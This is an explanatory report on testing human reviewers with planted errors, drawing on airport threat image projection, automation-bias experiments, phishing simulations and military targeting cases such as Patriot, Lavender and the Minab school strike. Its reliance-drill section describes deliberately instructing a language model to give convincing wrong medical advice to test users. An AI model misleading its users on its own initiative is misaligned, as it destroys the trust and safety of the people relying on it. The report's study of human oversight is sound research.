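TIP also lets researchers study screeners at work, where real threats are too rare to measure performance. They can use it to study how long someone can safely watch the monitor. EU rules limit a session to 20 minutes. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), suggests that this limit probably comes from laboratory research on the vigilance decrement.

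The thesis describes a 2016 study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez that used TIP records from sessions of up to 30 minutes. Hit rates fell by two percentage points over time, but only when screeners were handling more than 5.4 images a minute.

Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study at an airport where screeners worked in a room away from the checkpoint. They let 22 screeners continue for up to an hour, or stop earlier if they felt tired. The analysis covered about 250,000 bags, including more than 6,000 with projections. Again, the hit rate fell during a session only when the workload was high. As a session went on, the screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search, whatever the workload.

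A more conservative criterion would lead screeners to stop fewer bags and find fewer threats. This pattern does not prove that sensitivity stayed the same, because the system could not measure how many hand searches were unnecessary. Screeners could also choose when to stop screening, and averaged about 35 minutes, so the results from later in the hour came disproportionately from people who felt able to continue.

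Over the four months, the screeners found a larger share of projections, sent more bags for a hand search and spent longer on each image. They may have become more careful, but seasonal changes in what passengers carry and taking part in a study could also have contributed. All of the screeners worked with TIP throughout, so the study cannot show whether TIP caused the improvement.

### Whether projections help screeners find real threats

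On its web page *Threat Image Projection*, archived in 2009, the TSA stated that it projects threats "so our security officers remain focused and attentive". In its 2008 regulation, the European Commission likewise gave improving screeners' performance as the purpose of TIP. Buser and colleagues found in covert tests that screeners who were good at finding projections were also good at finding real items, but this does not support the claim that TIP improves performance.

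Comparing covert test results with TIP switched on and off would directly test whether it improves detection, but none of the airport studies described here did so. They all took place where TIP was already running, and none varied the projection rate to see whether detection of real items changed. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes an experiment planned for the US Federal Aviation Administration to compare screeners' performance on real threats, projected items and whole-bag images. It contains no results, and the experiment would have tested whether the images were realistic, not whether TIP improves detection.

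An airport would need about 940 covert tests with TIP and another 940 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 79% and 84%. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study ran about 300 usable tests a year, so this would take it more than six years. A difference of ten percentage points would take about two years to detect. Many countries also require airports to use TIP, which makes it hard to switch off for an experiment. Several airports could pool their tests. They could also vary the projection rate within the permitted range, but a modest change might have too small an effect to detect.

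Signal detection theory gives some reason to expect projections to help. At the real prevalence of guns, the idealised observer would catch only about 0.03% of them. If projections raised the prevalence to 2.9% and the observer treated real and projected guns alike, it would catch about 44%. Real screeners would gain much less, because they already give extra weight to misses and stop many bags for other reasons.

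Professional screeners do respond to prevalence. In another experiment in the thesis, 71 of them searched images for an hour on two occasions, once with threats in half of the images and once with threats in one in eight. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Their criterion shifted between the first 20 minutes and the next 20, then held steady, even though they knew the prevalence in advance, so being told how common threats were evidently did not have the full effect of encountering them.

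That supports planting threats over just reminding screeners that threats exist. But even the lower prevalence in that experiment was 12.5%, more than four times the projection rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. The bursts and probe trials that improved detection in other experiments also made targets much more common than TIP does. Nobody has established that projecting a threat into one bag in 35 is enough to change how screeners treat the rest.

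Feedback from projections could teach screeners what unfamiliar threats look like. Schwaninger, who helped develop both a TIP system and a commercial training programme, wrote in 2004 that TIP was "not very powerful" for training because it shows too few threats. He reported that 72 screeners who used the training programme for six months improved their d′ on new bombs by about 71%. As he described it, the study had no untrained comparison group, so repeated testing could account for part of the gain. Still, a screener can see far more threats in a 20-minute training session than in 20 minutes at a checkpoint.

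TIP could also make screeners worse at dealing with real threats. Buser and colleagues repeat Schwaninger's 2009 warning that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no projection was present. A screener might see what looks like a gun, press the button, read that there was no projection, and conclude that the object must be harmless.

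Experience would encourage this mistake. With projections in 2.9% of bags and real guns in about one in 116,000, a screener would see more than 3,000 projected threats for each real gun. Almost every obvious weapon would be a test, and most alarms without a projection would turn out to be shampoo or a misidentified tool, even though only those alarms can be real. Airports guard against the mistake by requiring a search of the bag, and Buser and colleagues add that frequent covert tests help screeners expect real threats as well as projected ones.

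A strike officer could misread the same kind of message. An officer who rejects a nomination and then learns that it was not a planted test may take this as a sign that the rejection was a mistake and approve the strike, even though a real nomination can still be invalid. Airport staff can check a bag by opening it. The military would need to investigate the officer's objection before revealing whether the nomination was a test.

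## Planted errors in machine advice and simulated phishing emails

A projected gun tests whether a screener notices an object, but a planted strike nomination would also test whether an officer is willing to disagree with software that is usually right. Experiments with faulty automation and the fake scam emails that many employers send to their staff are closer to that situation than baggage screening is.

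### Steady automation and missed failures

In the experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

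After about 20 minutes, people whose automation failed at a steady rate detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation failed at a varying rate. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, meaning that people check automation too little. Rarity can't fully explain the difference, because the automation failed often for some people in the steady group. Perhaps people are less likely to settle into trusting automation when its failure rate keeps changing. If so, planting invalid nominations in irregular clusters might keep officers more alert than spacing them evenly.

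People whose only task was to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People in visual search experiments also have only one task, yet they still miss rare targets, possibly because a T among Ls is harder to see than a malfunction. The monitoring result suggests that a strike-approval officer who also answers radio calls and writes reports is more likely to become complacent than one who only reviews nominations.

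Better automation also makes checking less rewarding. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research on what organisations must pay people to keep reviewing AI output carefully. That pay rises sharply as errors become rarer, so an organisation might rationally choose a less reliable system to keep reviewers engaged. Planted errors could be a cheaper solution, since an employer can reward people for finding them even when the software almost never fails.

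### Planted failures in training

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias in experts or novices. However, experiments in which trainees encounter actual failures show a narrow benefit.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and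 feedback made sure they knew about both.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too. Experiencing a single failure during the test was apparently about as effective as experiencing failures in training.

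The analysis included only 23 students, and the 18% figure represents two people, so the percentages are rough. But the difference at the first failure is large, and it fits the evidence from visual search that people respond more to how often they encounter something than to what they hear about it.

For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. This is the part of the experiment most like an invalid nomination. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the others. They had learned to distrust the aid when it raised no alarm, but they still trusted its diagnoses.

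Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, who planted false diagnoses instead of missed alarms in training. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function they had seen fail. This is another reason to plant every kind of error that officers need to catch.

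Judging by their clicks, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about one in five of the students who followed the aid and ordered the wrong repair had just opened every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong.

If an officer did the same with a planted nomination, the military might mistake a misjudgment for reflexive approval. A record of which documents the officer opened, and for how long, would help distinguish the two. But it would not be enough on its own, because the students who checked everything and still ordered the wrong repair would have looked diligent in such a record.

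### Deliberately wrong advice to professionals

Students running an imaginary spacecraft have little expertise for judging a machine's advice. Recent trials have tested whether doctors' much greater expertise keeps them from following wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the doctors received the unmodified recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

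Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the recommendations contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some doctors who never saw the errors.

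The trial did not include doctors working without AI, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Correct advice might raise doctors' scores above what they would achieve alone, so some of the 14 points could come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that found much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

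| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. With a correct suggestion, they had hardly any advantage over the novices.

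In one experiment 50% of the recommendations were wrong, and in the other 30% of the later suggestions were. The results are therefore evidence of automation bias rather than of the low-prevalence effect, and they don't show what happens when one recommendation in a hundred is wrong. Frequent errors did not stop the radiologists from following the advice, perhaps because people who don't recognise an error can't learn from it that errors are common. This suggests that an officer who approves a planted nomination would learn from it only if told that it was planted.

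People may correct the same error less often if they think a machine made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it rather than another person. This comparison isolates the effect of the machine label better than the medical trials do. It also suggests that a military should present planted nominations as the software's own, because officers might examine them more critically if they seemed to come from a colleague.

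### Errors that come with evidence

A nomination usually comes with supporting material, such as images and database entries, which can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports how 46 doctors responded to answers from a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. They resisted 92% of its incorrect answers when no cited source supported the answer, but only 35% when at least one did.

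The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported an answer, and those already convinced by the answer may have been readier to say that it did. The gap may therefore overstate how much the citations changed their minds. It is still a reason not to plant only nominations with thin files. An officer who rejects those might still approve the more dangerous kind of nomination, one that an old database entry appears to confirm.

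Looking for more evidence does not always help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from an older version of GPT-4 and let them research the answers online. Participants then became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In another of their experiments, people read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. A file that included the best case against the strike could help an officer in a similar way, though the officer might also reject more valid nominations.

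Researchers who plant errors also have to decide how far each error should spread. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants used an AI tool that produced a plan for a writing task and then a draft based on it. The researchers left some plans correct to test whether participants would reject good ones. In others they planted errors, such as a missing step, and carried each one over into the draft. If the draft had contradicted the plan, participants could have found the problem just by comparing the two. An error in a planted nomination should likewise appear everywhere a real one would. Changing the coordinates on the first page but not on the map would make the error easier to catch than a database error that runs through the whole file.

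### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed turning this research method into a routine workplace test. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse. Users who reject the bad advice pass, and those who accept it are flagged as possibly over-reliant.

Under their definition, a user is over-reliant only when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve more effectively alone. An officer who approves an invalid nomination is therefore not over-reliant if they would have made the same mistake without the software. The drill does not measure how the user would have done alone, so the organisation has to know or assume this when it chooses which error to plant.

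Hunter and colleagues divide the process into five steps. The investigator first decides how to impair the advice. The error should be serious enough to matter but not too obvious, and the investigator can introduce it by editing the AI's response by hand or instructing the model to mislead. In their example, a model that normally answered a medical question correctly gave a convincing explanation for the wrong heart defect when instructed to mislead. If it is unclear in advance how serious an error must be to matter, they suggest planting errors of varying severity.

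The second step is to assess the risk, and the third is to run the drill. The investigator then checks for harm, corrects any decision that relied on the bad advice, and debriefs the user. The last step is to correct over-reliance, starting with a warning and following with a course if the problem persists. If many users fail, the organisation may need to redesign the work or even remove the AI.

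An unannounced drill during normal work shows most realistically how people behave, but someone may act on the planted error before the investigator can stop them. A drill in a separate training environment avoids that danger, but people may behave differently there. Hunter and colleagues base the choice on how confident the investigator is of ending the drill before it causes serious harm. They advise investigators to be less confident where people work under time pressure or make irreversible decisions.

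The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a deliberate medical error, and the email system would block the doctor from sending anything during the drill. Most emails to patients can wait, so a short delay would do little harm.

At the other extreme, they consider nuclear command and control too dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user, so they would confine drills to a dedicated training environment. They apply the same rule to a conventional military example, in which operators use AI to detect hostile activity from satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance. They suggest making the training sessions long enough to require sustained vigilance, to recover some realism. They do not discuss officers who approve strikes, but a strike is at least as hard to reverse as a decision about a threat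 alert, so their reasoning appears to rule out live drills for those officers too.

Rare drills also measure individual performance poorly. In the email example, if doctors needed about 100 tests each for a reasonably consistent score, as baggage screeners did, each would have to review about 100,000 drafts. One failed drill is a good reason to talk to someone about the error, but it is poor evidence that the person is more careless than their colleagues.

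Hunter and colleagues propose the drill and outline a trial to test it. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two deliberate errors, with feedback after each. The researchers could compare the groups' scores on the remaining questions to see whether the drill reduced over-reliance or just made people reject good advice. An optional fourth group would get the errors without feedback, to help separate the effect of the feedback from that of the errors.

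Nobody appears to have published results from such a trial. The medical experiments show that planted errors can identify people who follow bad advice, but did not test whether those people checked more carefully afterwards. The spacecraft experiments tested this, but only with small groups of students over a few hours.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest a similar test for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They call the planted errors "canaries" and propose that a missed canary should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving the same share. This tracking adds no work for the reviewer and shows no one false information, though a shorter review can also mean that the reviewer has become more skilled.

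Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance instead of supporting them. They also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. For example, an officer whose promotion depended on catching canaries would have good reason to learn what they look like.

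### What simulated phishing measures

Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills to phishing simulations, which many organisations already use. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files. In a simulation, the employer sends fake phishing emails to its own staff and records who clicks. As with a nomination, the recipient of an email has to decide whether to trust it, usually while busy with other work, and nearly all the emails they receive are genuine.

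Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested the effect of rarity in *Hacking the Human* (2018). Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of attack frequency, much as it did for rare items in the Airport Scanner game. Sawyer and Hancock called the result a prevalence paradox, because a filter that blocks more attacks leaves people worse at spotting the ones that get through. Software that nominates fewer invalid targets could likewise leave officers worse at spotting the ones it does nominate. At 1%, each participant received only three attacks, enough to compare groups but too few to show much about any one person.

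Studies in real workplaces are much larger. *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), by Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun, describes a 15-month experiment in which more than 14,000 employees of one company received simulated phishing emails among their normal messages. Some of those who fell for one were taken to a training page that explained what they had missed, a common practice in the industry. The training did not make them more resistant to later emails, and they may have become more vulnerable. One explanation the researchers offer is that the page gave people a false sense that the company was protecting them from the consequences of clicking.

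Grant Ho and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, who were randomly assigned to different kinds of training or to none. On average, trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

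When employees clicked on a simulated phishing email, they spent a minute or less on the training page that followed in about three-quarters of cases, and many closed it at once. People who completed an interactive version did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Feedback on a planted nomination could also fail if busy officers closed the window without reading it.

The wording of the email affected click rates far more than training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. A hospital could substantially raise or lower its reported failure rate by choosing a harder or easier email. As with projected threats, results from different years are comparable only if the tests are equally difficult.

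More than half of the hospital's employees had clicked on at least one of the emails by the end of the eight months. Even if every employee had the same 7% chance of clicking on any given email, 52% would have clicked at least once after ten emails. An organisation that retrained every employee who clicked once would eventually retrain most of its staff, without having identified the ones who most needed it.

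These trials test the training attached to planted emails better than they test planting itself. Employees in the untrained groups also received simulated phishing, because the researchers had no other way to measure how often they clicked. So neither trial can show whether people who receive fake emails become more careful than people who receive none. The airport records also lack a comparison with screeners who saw no planted targets.

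The phishing trials also used very few planted emails. An employee who receives 50 emails a day would get about 8,500 in eight months, so ten simulated ones would be roughly one in 850, far below even the European airport's rate of one bag in 35. The trials are strong evidence that occasional tests followed by a short lesson do little, but weak evidence about a queue in which planted items are common enough to affect what people expect.

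Planted emails can also damage employees' trust in their employer. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent staff an email promising a $650 holiday bonus, then told about 500 people who had responded that they had failed a phishing test. After public criticism, it apologised. The test was realistic, since an attacker could well have used the same lure, but employees reasonably objected to their own company falsely promising them money. Hunter and colleagues expect reliance drills to cause similar problems. People may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

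Lain and colleagues found that having employees report suspicious emails was more useful than testing them. They added a reporting button to the company's email program, and employees kept using it throughout the 15 months. Because so many people were looking for suspicious messages, the company could detect a new phishing campaign quickly even though many individuals missed it. Strike approval lacks this advantage if only one officer sees each nomination. But a button for flagging doubts would let an officer question a nomination without rejecting it, and a planted nomination could then test whether the officer noticed a problem as well as whether they approved the strike.

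## How people have reviewed machine-nominated military targets

Airports can count how many planted threats their screeners find. No comparable figures are public for officers who approve strikes, so the evidence comes mainly from a few disasters and two survey experiments.

A disaster is evidence of reflexive approval only if a careful reviewer could have prevented it with the information available. A missed error is one that a reviewer would have found by examining the file. An undetectable error leaves no sign in the file. A tolerated error is one that an organisation expects and accepts because it wants speed or more targets. In all three cases someone approves an invalid nomination, but more careful reading prevents only missed errors.

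### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system whose computer tracks flying objects, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

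Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a series of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. They queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have replied automatically that it was friendly, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

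The display showed a missile and nothing contradicted it, so reading it more carefully would probably not have helped much. More time or another source of information might have helped. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, not on identifying false alarms.

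The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. This makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people may be too slow to intervene. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles in the first 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

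Enemy missiles were therefore very rare in the sky, but mistakes were common among Patriot's engagements. It fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. The software's error rate was higher if crews recognised some false alarms and held their fire. The low-prevalence effect is a poor explanation for errors this common, unless the crews' expectations came from exercises in which the computer was nearly always right. Trust in the software and lack of time are more likely causes.

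### Lavender and tolerated errors

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli military system. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that the system used AI to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. It had approved the system for wide use after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred and found this error rate. The people wrongly identified included men who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

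The Israeli military denied this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also think the reports of decisions made within seconds are probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before an attack. They argue this in a footnote, without examining the evidence in detail, so it does not settle how long the reviews took.

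At 10%, invalid nominations would be rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to occur. But if Abraham's sources are right, the officers were not looking for most of them. Checking that a target is male can't reveal that he merely shares a militant's name, however carefully an officer does it. The army knew the error rate and still chose that check, so it tolerated these errors.

Kahn and colleagues reject the claim that reviews took seconds, but they also hold commanders responsible for the level of risk. Commanders would learn little from a planted nomination if the officer approved it by following their instructions.

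The reported 10% is the share of Lavender's identifications that were wrong, not the share of wrong identifications that officers approved. The figure would be the same if officers had caught half of those errors.

### What reviewers could have known about the Minab school

The school that the United States struck in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026) summarised CNN's reporting on the strike for Xinhua, China's state news agency. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and an image from December 2025 showed what appeared to be people playing in the schoolyard.

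People could learn about the school without satellite imagery. It had its own website and had been active online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

The analyst's note that the military missed dated from 2019. The analyst had entered it in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the school several times but never updated the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target despite the analyst's concerns.

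The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. An officer with only the outdated entry would have seen a naval facility and no sign of a school.

However, the officer could have known that the entry was unreliable. According to 袁's summary, both MIDB and MARS contained clear warnings, which commanders ignored, that information about Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Pentagon leaders had been pressing for targets, and analysts gave priority to missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. When the war began, many lower-priority entries were still out of date, including the one for the school.

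If the warning applied to every Iranian target, reviewers would have learned from it that they needed newer information, but not which entry was wrong. They might also have stopped noticing a warning they saw constantly. But according to CNN's sources, commanders deliberately accepted the risk of using old data to save time. On that account, Minab was partly a tolerated error, though there is no evidence that the commanders knew they were approving a strike on a school.

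Other checks could have provided the missing information. US targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the operation, used vetting before this strike.

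Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) describes safeguards that US forces had adopted in recent years, including using several intelligence sources and teams who advise on nearby civilians. It argues that reliance on outdated information would suggest that those safeguards had failed. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the United States had not discussed this target with the Israeli military before the strike, so Israel did not provide a second check either.

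### Maven's disputed role

It is uncertain whether a machine nominated the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. But the New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. US officials told the newspaper that a common human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

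Kaine's letter refers to preselected target lists for the first strikes. If the school was on such a list because of its old database entry, Maven may have helped process the strike without nominating the target.

The official investigation might answer this question. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* cites people briefed on the early findings, who said the findings did not yet explain who had failed to verify the data. The investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. In July, a group of senators demanded the full report in a letter that cites a reported death toll of at least 175, including about 120 children (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published the report in late September.

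In Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources said that, as of early July, military leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the Pentagon intended the independent investigation to replace that stage. The official said the investigation was delayed because failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes needed further examination.

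The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

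These changes could let reviewers detect some errors they couldn't before, because a flag about a possible school gives them something to investigate. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, and a flag prevents a strike only if someone acts on it. Officers may also assume that a target without a flag is valid, much as the students in the spacecraft experiments relied on an alarm that usually worked.

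### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Experiments avoid some of the uncertainty in these cases because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly obscured picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, and they could compare its wings and tail with a guide.

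After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The algorithm or analyst was described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was correct.

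People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn used a model to estimate how this rate varied when the advice came from AI. The estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

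Changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, though, because half of the advice was correct. Participants also found the task difficult, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would be expected to give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. People who got all the practice rounds right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% among those who got none right.

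### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3). Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the rounds they analysed, including those with correct advice.

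The comparison does not establish that military education helped the cadets resist bad advice, although it may have. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds correct, compared with 52% for the public. The estimates adjust for this difference and for age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, but not for everything else that distinguishes the cadets from young people in nine countries who took the survey three years earlier. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

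Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take the greater reliance on tested advisers as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since relying more on a tested system is usually reasonable. But the supposedly well-tested advisers in this experiment were no more likely to be right. An officer who hears that targeting software has passed extensive tests might likewise become more willing to accept its bad nominations.

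The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading. They say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis includes 516 of the roughly 524 easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

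People sometimes err by rejecting correct information from a machine, and distrust of software would not prevent such errors. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case in which a crew under extreme stress overrode correct output from the ship's Aegis combat system.

Neither experiment could measure reflexive approval, because participants had to judge each picture before they saw the advice. An officer working through an approval queue sees the software's nomination first and can accept it without forming an independent opinion. The advice was also wrong half the time, so the results don't show what people do when errors are rare. Cadets who followed 8% of bad recommendations in a 12-minute survey might follow far more after months of using software that is almost never wrong.

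### Why there is no rate of reflexive approval

A military would need to know how many nominations officers approved, and how many of those files they had properly examined, to calculate how often they approve reflexively. Calculating a miss rate also requires the total number of invalid nominations, including those officers rejected. News reports rarely contain these numbers because journalists seldom cover correctly rejected nominations.

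Suppose officers approve 3,000 strikes and one hits a school. They may have received 100 invalid nominations and caught 99 of them, or they may have received only that one and approved everything unread. The public would see the same disaster in either case. The number of known errors is probably also an undercount, since an attack on a school attracts far more attention than one on a wrongly identified warehouse.

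The speed of a campaign does not show how many people reviewed its targets or how long they took. If Maven suggested 1,000 targets in a day, one person working for 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, while a hundred people dividing the work would have had almost two and a half hours. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. That suggests fewer people may now be available to notice a mistake, but it does not show the number of reviewers or their review times in Iran.

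Interviews with officers can't provide a reliable rate either, but officers can explain why an approval was quick, which a computer log can't show. For example, if a log shows 20 seconds per target, which might look like carelessness, an officer may explain that the only required check was whether the target was a man.

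## Incidents in which tests and real events were confused

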